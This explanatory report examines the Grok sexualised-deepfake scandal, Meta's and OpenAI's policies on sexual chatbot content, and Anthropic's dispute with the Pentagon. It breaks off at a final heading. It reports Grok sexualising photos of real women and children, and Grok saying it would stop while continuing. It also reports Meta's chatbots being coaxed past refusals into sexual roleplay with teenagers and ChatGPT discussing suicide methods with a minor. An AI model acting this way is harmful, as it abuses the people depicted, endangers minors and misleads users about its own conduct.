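*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. Some teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina, and other users then asked Grok to sexualize the same girl, with requests that ranged from a bikini to an explicit pose. Grok complied in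 every such case the report lists.

People had probably been using Grok to undress others since June or July 2025, before the new editing feature, but the practice grew sharply at New Year. The @grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). The editing feature and Musk's post came only two days apart, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

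The surge coincided with heavy use of X. On 6 January Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said the network had just had the highest engagement in its history, without mentioning the images.

Objecting to Grok did not reliably stop it from producing images. Ashley St. Clair, who sued over images of herself, told PBS that Grok replied that it knew she had not consented and would stop, then went on producing more explicit pictures. The reply was only generated text, so it did not block her photographs or change what the next user could request.

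### How many images, and of what

Three groups produced detailed counts, each using AI models to sort more pictures than people could look at. They measured slightly different things.

| Who counted | Images examined | Period | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Forensics (Bouchaud) | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| The New York Times (Conger and colleagues) | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
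| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |

Bouchaud collected images without filtering by content and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to label whether each one showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether they were in minimal attire such as underwear or a bikini. Of the people in minimal attire, 81% appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions, but a check that small has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so "around half" is a safer reading than 53%. Bouchaud says the collection was not exhaustive and draws no conclusions beyond it.

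The CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to classify a random sample of images. According to Red Hot Cyber, the classifier had an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines the share of flagged images that belonged in the category with the share of images in the category that the model flagged. The CCDH counted 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, 101 of which appeared to show children. It scaled these counts up to estimates of 3,002,712 and 23,338, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* repeats.

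The estimates are less exact than their digits suggest. Sampling error could shift the total by perhaps 30,000 images either way, but the definition of a sexualized image affects it far more. The CCDH counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions and of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from images of people Grok had invented, and the total is not a count of three million victims.

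The estimate for children rests on only 101 pictures. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. People checked each picture by hand, which removes adults the classifier mistook for children but can't recover children it missed. The CCDH also estimated that Grok made about 9,900 cartoon-style sexualised images of children, in addition to the photorealistic ones.

Bouchaud found fewer in the AI Forensics images. About 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger, and a manual search of those turned up 30 young women or girls in minimal clothing, some of the children apparently under five. If those 30 were representative of all 4.6 million images, the total would be about 6,900. The two estimates cover different periods and use different definitions, so neither refutes the other, but both are in the thousands.

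Conger and colleagues made a deliberately conservative count and included only women. The reporters used one AI model to find women in the pictures and another to classify whether the images were sexual, and they checked a selection by hand. Their total of 1.8 million sexual images works out at about 8,300 an hour, compared with 11,400 an hour for the CCDH.

Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported an earlier analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh, which found about 6,700 images an hour over one day. The estimates are reasonably close, given their different definitions and days. All three estimates are far above the scale of earlier deepfake sites. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

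### From blaming users to blocking bikinis

xAI was slow to say anything. Some early news reports quoted an apology from Grok for an image of two girls aged about 12 to 16, but a user had asked the chatbot to write it, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) points out. A clearer sign that the company had noticed came from Parsa Tajik, an xAI employee, who told a user that the team was looking at tighter guardrails, according to Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026). Musk's first reaction was to laugh at the pictures, as Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, recalls.

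X's safety team responded on 3 January by holding users responsible. It said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, including permanent suspension. Any such punishment would come after Grok had published the picture. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026; CSAM means child sexual abuse material) noted that the statement included no apology and no changes to Grok.

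On 9 January X limited image editing through the @grok account to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues date this to 8 January and say it greatly reduced the number of images. A subscription leaves a payment record, which might discourage some people. But subscribers could still edit images to undress strangers, and Grok's website still produced graphic sexual images for free, according to a timeline by Futurism, a technology news site. Common Sense Media accused xAI of making money from the abuse instead of stopping it.

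In his fullest defence, on 14 January, Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok, and that Grok's operating principle was to "obey the laws of any given country or state". He said the company fixed the bug immediately if "adversarial hacking" of prompts produced something unexpected. The complaints were about sexualised images of minors, often in bikinis, and TechRadar observed that hardly anyone had accused Grok of making naked ones.

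The same day, X announced that it was blocking @grok edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The German broadcaster DW reported that the block also covered paying subscribers. X also began blocking users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

By then, such images had already become less common on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that people in minimal attire made up less than 10% of @grok's images on 13 and 14 January, down from about half. The announcement came so late in that period that the paywall, or changes xAI had not yet announced, probably caused some of the drop.

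Testers could still get round the new limits. On 15 January Common Sense Media obtained revealing deepfakes with a free account. It also reports that people used less obvious wording or virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Its test came a day after the announcement, so some measures might not have been fully in place. A week later Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

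The larger gap was outside X, on Grok's website and app, where people could still generate full nudity and sexual acts, and where AI Forensics was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors on 19 January. X itself still hosted 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample on 15 January, according to Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine. Even after X took down a post, its picture could remain available to anyone with the direct link.

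Reuters later tested whether Grok would produce sexualised images from photographs of people when told that they objected. Its reporters invented scenarios, stating in their prompts that the pictures showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not consented, and sometimes adding that the person was shy or had survived abuse. Grok still produced sexualised images. Meta's Llama refused, replying in one case that causing such distress was "not okay".

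In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Police had already arrested him on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI says he broke its terms of service by designing prompts to defeat its safeguards, and it is seeking damages and a permanent ban. The case appears to be the first that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. At the same time, xAI was defending itself in London's High Court and elsewhere against claims that it was responsible for what Grok's users made.

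The company kept to this position when Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November 2026. In a statement that day, it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said protecting children was "non-negotiable". It said the people responsible had been "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it had promptly tightened them. It also said that classifiers screen every prompt before Grok makes an image and every image afterwards (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

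Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate filters of this kind. Both accounts could be true at different times, since the company says it has strengthened its protections during the year. At the start of January, at least, the filters were missing or very weak. Bouchaud found that Grok had carried out a request to replace a Nazi flag with an ISIS flag, which even a crude prompt filter should have caught.

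The statement also says the company notifies law enforcement. US companies do this largely through the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. xAI had sent it more than 135,000 reports since the start of 2025, but Oregon says fewer than 13,500 were initially usable, because the rest lacked information investigators needed. Reports from xAI and X together rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The increase might reflect more abuse, better detection or both.

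### Declared policy and broken rules

Offering the companions and Spicy mode was xAI's open policy. The company designed and promoted them, and warned users to expect sexual situations. Better filters would not satisfy people who think a mainstream chatbot should not offer erotic roleplay, because they object to the policy itself. Children's access is a separate problem, because xAI meant the material for adults but did almost nothing to check users' ages.

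Sexualised images of children broke both xAI's written rules and X's stated "zero tolerance", so they were a failure of enforcement, but xAI's other instructions made that failure more likely. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* reported that Grok's guidance placed "no restrictions" on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes and told it to assume that users had good intentions. Alex Georges, an AI safety researcher, told the outlet that this made it "incredibly easy" to produce abuse material. A model often can't tell whether the person in a picture is 17 or 19, so instructions that settle doubtful cases in the user's favour will allow some sexualised images of children.

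The most typical images from the episode, pictures of adult strangers in bikinis, are harder to classify. xAI's policy at the time barred showing real people "in a pornographic manner", and a bikini picture arguably isn't pornographic. Musk's legal standard leaves the same gap wherever no law covers such an image. It is also hard to apply, because the user and the woman may be in different countries and a VPN can hide where the user is. For adult content, Musk has said in a comment quoted by IBTimes UK that Grok should allow roughly what is shown in R-rated films, which American cinemas let under-17s see only with an adult. He meant this for imaginary adults, so it doesn't help with photographs of real ones. Until 14 January, xAI had no clear public rule against the most common form of the abuse, and much of the abuse therefore followed from the policy.

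The company's explanation that users evaded its safeguards fits people who used indirect wording after the January block, and it may well fit the man xAI sued. It doesn't fit the first two weeks, when users simply typed "put her in a bikini" and Grok did it.

xAI's handling of the website and app looks more like a choice about where to enforce a rule. By mid-January xAI could stop most such edits on X, where journalists and regulators were watching, but it left the same model's private versions much looser. Those versions may have needed separate engineering work, which would explain some delay, but that hardly explains why deepfakes were still there in June and disappeared once reporters asked about them.

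Virginia's lawsuit alleges that xAI saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in allowing explicit deepfakes, Dupré reports. The public evidence shows only that xAI advertised looser limits, that traffic on X reached a record while the deepfakes were spreading, and that the company first restricted the feature by charging for it.

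## Meta's and OpenAI's retreats on sexual chat

Meta and OpenAI also loosened their rules on sexual material, but both later pulled back. Meta released chatbots that would engage in sexual roleplay, even with teenagers, then restricted them in stages as staff, journalists and the state of New Mexico objected. OpenAI promised erotica for adults but withdrew the plan before launch. Leaks and lawsuits have made some internal discussions public, so the evidence on whether executives loosened safeguards because of competitors is better than it is for xAI.

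### What Meta's guidelines allowed

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its 200-odd pages defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta AI, the company's assistant, and the other chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters story, quotes a rule that let a chatbot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The document's examples of acceptable replies included admiring remarks about the body of a shirtless eight-year-old.

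The guidelines did bar chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable and from describing sexual acts to a child during roleplay, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. They therefore ruled out explicit sex but allowed romantic talk, so a chatbot could still flirt with a child.

Meta's guidelines for staff were much stricter about pictures of real people than about conversations with children. Meta AI was supposed to refuse to show the singer Taylor Swift naked, the kind of image that later made Grok notorious. If a user asked for a picture of her topless and covering herself with her hands, the model could instead produce one of her holding an enormous fish.

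Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the guidelines. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the passages about children were mistakes that contradicted the company's policies. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Stone also admitted that the company had inconsistently enforced its ban on sexual roleplay with minors.

Meta's guidelines were long enough that a mistake could have gone unnoticed, but several departments approved them, which makes it harder to blame one careless drafter. Senator Markey's office published a letter to Meta pointing out that the company had used the guidelines internally and changed them only when the press exposed them.

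The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* had already made some of the chatbots' behaviour public in April 2025. Reporters held hundreds of test conversations. Meta AI took part in sexual roleplay with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even when the user began by giving their age and school grade. It often refused at first, but reporters could regularly get past the refusal by asking it to go back to the previous scene.

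Meta called the tests manipulative and so contrived that they were "hypothetical". The reporters did steer the conversations, so their results don't show how often real teenagers had such chats. But Meta's own staff had found the same weakness. One employee wrote that the AI would break its rules within a few prompts even after a user said they were 13. NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Meta's chatbots violated the company's content policies up to 67% of the time in internal tests. That figure was the worst result, so the average was presumably lower.

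### Whether Meta loosened its rules because of rivals

According to the Journal, while start-ups were filling app stores with sexual companions, Meta at first kept strict limits on racy conversation, which suited a company that sells advertising and serves all ages. At the hacker conference Defcon in 2023, contestants tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave. Meta's was much harder to get to misbehave than its rivals', but it was also more boring.

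Product managers told staff afterwards that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was upset that the team was being too cautious. Meta then exempted romantic roleplay from its ban on explicit content, even though staff had warned that adults would be able to have sexual conversations with characters portrayed as children, and that children would be able to use sexual bots.

In autumn 2024 Zuckerberg complained again, asking why the bots needed such strict conversational limits. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he said, according to employees. The remark is the most direct evidence of a competitive motive at either company, but the employees are unnamed, and a Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

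Even if the quotation is accurate, it expresses a fear of being late to a new kind of product. Snapchat and TikTok are social apps that Meta had underestimated, not chatbots with weaker safeguards. The Defcon episode is closer to a race to the bottom, because Meta relaxed its rules after its chatbot compared badly with its rivals'. But the Journal's sources don't say that Zuckerberg pointed to a particular rival or that Meta was losing users to one.

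Meta also went further than its large competitors. The Journal describes it as the only one of the top companies to offer a full range of social interaction, including romantic roleplay. In April 2025 adults could still have such roleplay with bots that described themselves as high-school students, which appeared to differ from what the free versions of Google's Gemini and ChatGPT allowed. If Meta was following other companies, they were probably start-ups. Grok is also a poor explanation for the first loosening, because xAI released it three months after the Defcon contest.

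In January 2026, New Mexico's attorney general filed internal Meta messages in a lawsuit against the company. Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to companion chatbots that safety staff warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). A fuller version of the story, on LexisNexis under the same title, quotes a summary of a February 2024 meeting. According to the summary, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to present its approach in terms of "choice and non-censorship", to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have racier conversations about sex.

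Those are arguments about freedom, similar to those Musk makes for Grok. No one cites a rival as the reason in the messages Reuters describes. The messages are also second-hand, since the filing contained none that Zuckerberg wrote himself.

The messages give mixed evidence about Zuckerberg's position on safeguards. In February 2024, one employee reported that he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using under-age characters for romance. Meta cited this message in its defence and accused the state of cherry-picking. But in March another employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls and that generative AI managers had refused, saying Zuckerberg had made the decision.

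Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, doubted the whole approach. He worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions, asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that, and predicted a backlash.

Clegg was right about the backlash. In August, Senator Schatz's office (2025) published a letter from senators troubled by reports that Meta's leaders had lost patience with cautious managers and safety measures that made chatbots "boring". The senators said Meta had strong financial incentives. That may well be true, but a company can want more engagement from its users without having a competitor in mind.

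### How Meta tightened its rules

Meta restricted its chatbots in several steps.

| Date | What Meta changed | What had just happened, or was about to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2024 | Barred registered teenagers from bots that other users had made | Safety staff and senior executives had lobbied Zuckerberg |
| By April 2025 | Stopped Meta AI from going beyond kissing in roleplay with registered teenagers | The Journal had shown Meta its findings |
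| August 2025 | Deleted the guidelines that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children | Reuters had asked about them |
| January 2026 | Removed teenagers' access to AI companions until it had built a new version | New Mexico's trial was due to start in February |

The Decoder (2025) reported that after the Reuters story, Meta also began blocking conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance. The 2025 changes closely followed journalists' questions, which suggests that publicity drove them. Lobbying by staff had worked once before, but only partly, because registered teenagers kept access to the company's own assistant.

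The removal in January 2026 came soon after the Grok image scandal, but Reuters doesn't connect the two. The approaching trial is a more likely reason, since Meta knew that the state had its internal messages. Earlier measures had tried to filter out harmful conversations, but this one removed teenagers' access to the companions altogether. It depended on Meta knowing which users were teenagers, so a 14-year-old who had registered as an adult would have kept access.

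These restrictions protected minors and left adults largely alone. In April 2025, when Meta limited roleplay for teenagers, it kept "romantic role-play" for adults.

### What the $375 million was for

The AI Safety Index reviewer who criticised Meta over children's safety cited a $375 million jury finding in the New Mexico lawsuit. That finding mostly concerned Facebook and Instagram, not AI. The state sued in December 2023, before Meta released its companion chatbots. The attorney general's team had posed as children on social media and recorded the sexual solicitations they received, according to *Yes, Mark Zuckerberg's social media products are harmful for children* (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026).

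On 24 March 2026 the jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, the Unfair Practices Act. Jurors agreed that the company had made false or misleading statements and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience. Meta said it would appeal.

According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jury reached the amount by counting 75,000 violations and imposing the maximum of $5,000 for each. The judge had told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them of its risks, or who would have stayed away if it had. The sum therefore reflects how many young people Meta misled, not how many had sexual conversations with a chatbot. It equals about 16 hours of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion.

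Chatbots played a larger part in the next stage of the case. After a second phase of the trial without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that Meta had created a public nuisance. He ordered it to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) puts the total at $942 million.

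Biedscheid was unimpressed by Meta's defence of its chatbots. He noted that the company had spent much of the trial explaining how often teenagers get round age checks, yet claimed to be surprised that they didn't use chatbots as instructed. He ordered Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. The order also bars adults in the state from using the chatbots to simulate such interactions with a minor. It lasts five years, although an appeal can suspend that period.

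Competition mattered more to the judge than it apparently had in Meta's internal messages. Although he found Meta's product harmful, he declined to require strict age checks at sign-up, partly because federal privacy law limits the collection of children's data and partly because Meta was the only company in the case. Burdening Meta alone, he wrote, would predictably "merely shift users to other, non-party platforms". Similarly, he left infinite scrolling and autoplay in place because rivals had them too.

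He made no such allowance for sexual chat with minors. Meta said it already prohibited these conversations, and it could hardly have argued that it needed them to compete.

### OpenAI's looser rules and the Raine lawsuit

OpenAI showed interest in allowing erotica well before it promised to do so. In its February 2025 Model Spec, the company said it was exploring ways to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings. The following month, it released an image generator that could depict adult public figures by name, which it had trained the previous generator to refuse.

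OpenAI justified the new specification by appealing to users' freedom. It was interested in erotica before xAI launched sexual companions and Spicy mode in the summer of 2025, so Grok's features can't have given OpenAI the idea, although they might have influenced what it did next.

Adam Raine's parents see OpenAI's rule changes very differently. Their son, a 16-year-old from Southern California, died by suicide in April 2025, and they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that ChatGPT gave him links to expert help as well as encouragement.

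In an amended complaint that October, the family alleged that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules on suicide. Earlier rules had required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, the family says, OpenAI told the model to stay in such conversations instead of ending them. In February 2025, it took suicide off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take care in risky situations.

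One argument for the change that the family attacks is that a flat refusal can leave a person in distress with nobody to talk to, and a sympathetic reply that points to a helpline may do more good. But a model that keeps talking has to respond well throughout the conversation, possibly for months, and even one bad answer can be dangerous.

OpenAI replied in court in November 2025, denying that it had caused Adam's death. It said that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Those points mainly concern who was responsible for his death and don't settle whether OpenAI had weakened its rules beforehand.

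In the lawsuit, the family alleges that OpenAI cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to release it a day before a Google event in May 2024. If true, that would be evidence that competition lowered safety by making OpenAI rush, but not that OpenAI copied weaker rules from Google.

### Adult mode

As late as August 2025, the month of the Raine lawsuit, Altman said in a podcast interview that he was proud OpenAI had resisted short-term temptations such as a "sex bot avatar". He acknowledged that such features could "juice growth or revenue". *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) doesn't quote him naming xAI, but xAI had released its sexual companions only weeks earlier, and a listener could easily have thought of them.

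Two months later Altman announced that ChatGPT would "treat adult users like adults" and offer erotica to those who had verified their age. He aimed to start in December. Futurism reported that many of OpenAI's staff and executives had not known he would promise this.

The reaction to the plan was hostile. The businessman Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children out and predicted that parents would stop letting them use ChatGPT. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to R-rated films, as Musk has done for Grok. He said the company would still forbid content that harmed others and would treat users in a mental-health crisis differently.

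Altman therefore justified the change on principle, and he did not say that OpenAI needed erotica to keep up with Grok or anyone else. His remark in August shows that he knew such features could bring in money. Only two months passed between his expression of pride in OpenAI's restraint and the announcement of a launch date. That timing makes a commercial motive plausible, but it isn't evidence that a particular rival prompted the change.

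OpenAI's plan was also narrower than what xAI sold. Adult mode would have covered written conversations but not pornographic images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. As designed, it would not have let users digitally undress strangers in photographs.

OpenAI did not launch adult mode in December, and an executive moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. In early March the company postponed it again, this time without a new date. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users, such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and personal, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). The company still intended to release adult mode at that point.

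### The errors in age prediction

Adult mode depended on ChatGPT's age-prediction system. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that when the system could not confidently confirm a user's age, it would give them the under-18 version.

That rule protects teenagers when the system is unsure of their age, but not when it mistakes them for adults. At one point it made that mistake with about 12% of minors, according to Engadget, citing The Wall Street Journal. ChatGPT had around 100 million teenage users a week, so that error rate would let about 12 million of them through. Not all of them would have looked for erotica, but even a small fraction would be a great many children. OpenAI said its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would be foolproof.

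The Next Web applies an error rate of about 10% to users in general rather than to minors specifically. A system could classify 90% of all users correctly and still miss more than 10% of minors, the people it most needs to recognise.

OpenAI could miss fewer minors by treating more doubtful accounts as under-age, but it would then wrongly restrict more adults, and some already resented having to prove their age. Requiring an identity document from everyone who wanted erotica would have kept out far more teenagers, but it would also have linked people's legal names to their sexual conversations. OpenAI stopped before launching erotica, so it never had to decide how to balance these concerns.

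### Why OpenAI shelved it

On 25 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put adult mode on hold indefinitely. OpenAI said it wanted to study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Reports on the decision also describe several other pressures.

The company's advisers on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan in January, The Decoder reports, because they expected that erotica would encourage emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. One adviser, thinking of users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the advisers it would go ahead anyway.

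Some employees doubted that erotica fitted OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual material, and engineers found it difficult to make them write it reliably. When the engineers trained them on sexual content, the models also produced scenarios involving incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out.

Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with what The Next Web, drawing on the Financial Times, calls "relatively small upside". Smaller and less closely watched companies already sold AI erotica. In the same week, OpenAI had listed the lawsuits over users' deaths among the main risks to its business.

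Investors and a change in business priorities probably determined when OpenAI shelved adult mode, although safety problems had made the project slower and riskier to finish. OpenAI had known its advisers' objections since January and still meant to launch in early March, so their concern for users' well-being was not enough by itself to stop the project. Between the delay and the shelving, the press reported the advisers' warning and the failures of age prediction, which made a launch more embarrassing. Meanwhile, OpenAI was cutting other consumer products, and it closed its video app Sora two days before the news about adult mode.

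Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026) ties the decision to stronger competition from Anthropic and Google in OpenAI's main business. Futurism likewise describes competitors taking OpenAI's paying customers. Neither Anthropic nor Google was winning those customers by selling erotica. In this case, competition seems to have discouraged OpenAI from loosening its rules, because companies that buy coding assistants have little use for sexual chat.

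The Grok scandal came between Altman's announcement and the shelving of adult mode, and it may have contributed to the shelving. The best evidence is Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026), which reports that the scandal had spooked investors, who were among those who objected to adult mode.

The other evidence that Grok influenced OpenAI's decision is weaker. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* mentions Grok's images of undressed people, and TechSpot contrasts ChatGPT with Spicy mode, but both comparisons are the journalists' own. OpenAI mentioned neither Grok nor xAI in its public explanations. The advisers objected in the same month as the Grok scandal, but they reportedly worried about dependence and children's access, which adult mode would have raised without Grok. The scandal may have made nervous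 investors more nervous, but it does not appear to be the main reason OpenAI stopped working on adult mode.

### After the shelving

Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT still restricted erotica, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), from Brazil's Crítica. OpenAI has described the project as on hold and has not ruled it out, so it could revive adult mode if its research or finances supported doing so.

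On 18 August, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users it identifies as 13 to 17, with tighter limits on self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sexual content. This version may not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the launch proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. OpenAI's principle of treating adults like adults is a stronger defence of allowing erotica than of letting a chatbot pretend to have feelings, since adults can also become dependent on such a chatbot.

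Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and rated it an unacceptable risk, the same rating it gave Grok in January. The chatbot failed in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that some of the guardrails OpenAI promised did not work as described.

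Even if the guardrails worked, they would protect only the teenagers whom OpenAI recognises as teenagers. If its system still mistakes some minors for adults, as it did while OpenAI was preparing adult mode, those minors get the ordinary version of ChatGPT.

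## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and how customers reacted

Meta and OpenAI changed their rules on sexual chat under pressure from journalists, courts and investors. Anthropic faced pressure from a customer, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In early 2026 the department told the company to drop two restrictions on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic refused, the government blacklisted it, and OpenAI took over the work. The dispute is probably the clearest public test so far of what a company loses or gains by keeping a restriction.

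### The two restrictions

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of Anthropic's lawsuits. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than the public, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

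Both limits were part of a usage policy that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. The company could not see the military's prompts, so the Pentagon could have broken the rules without Anthropic finding out. The dispute was over what the Pentagon would promise in a contract.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for each limit. He objected to mass domestic surveillance on principle. He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He argued that such surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up.

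His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, was mainly practical. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make it more reliable.

### The deadline and the refusal

The dispute grew out of talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. In January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

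Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, cutting it off from military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

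The Pentagon made a final offer on the night of 25 February. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the offer's compromise wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". Amodei wrote the next day that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

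### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon said it didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. DW reported that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Parnell and Amodei may have meant different things by surveillance, because Amodei was worried about bulk purchases of data that he believed were legal.

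The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said decisions about them belonged to the commander-in-chief and the American people. Thayer (2026) made a more measured argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He accepted that a company may criticise the government or refuse to do business with it, but said that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

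The Pentagon had some basis for this worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had offered to make exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called to ask in real time. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for a company to respond. But an exception would have given the Pentagon more freedom than its existing contract did.

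Amodei replied that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, in which case Anthropic would help with the transition.

Anthropic has a stronger case on weapons than on surveillance. A manufacturer should know what its product can't do safely, and saying so doesn't take any decision away from elected officials. On surveillance, by Amodei's own account, the company wanted to forbid something that Congress had not forbidden. But its refusal applied only to its own product, so the government could still buy AI elsewhere, and soon did.

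### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

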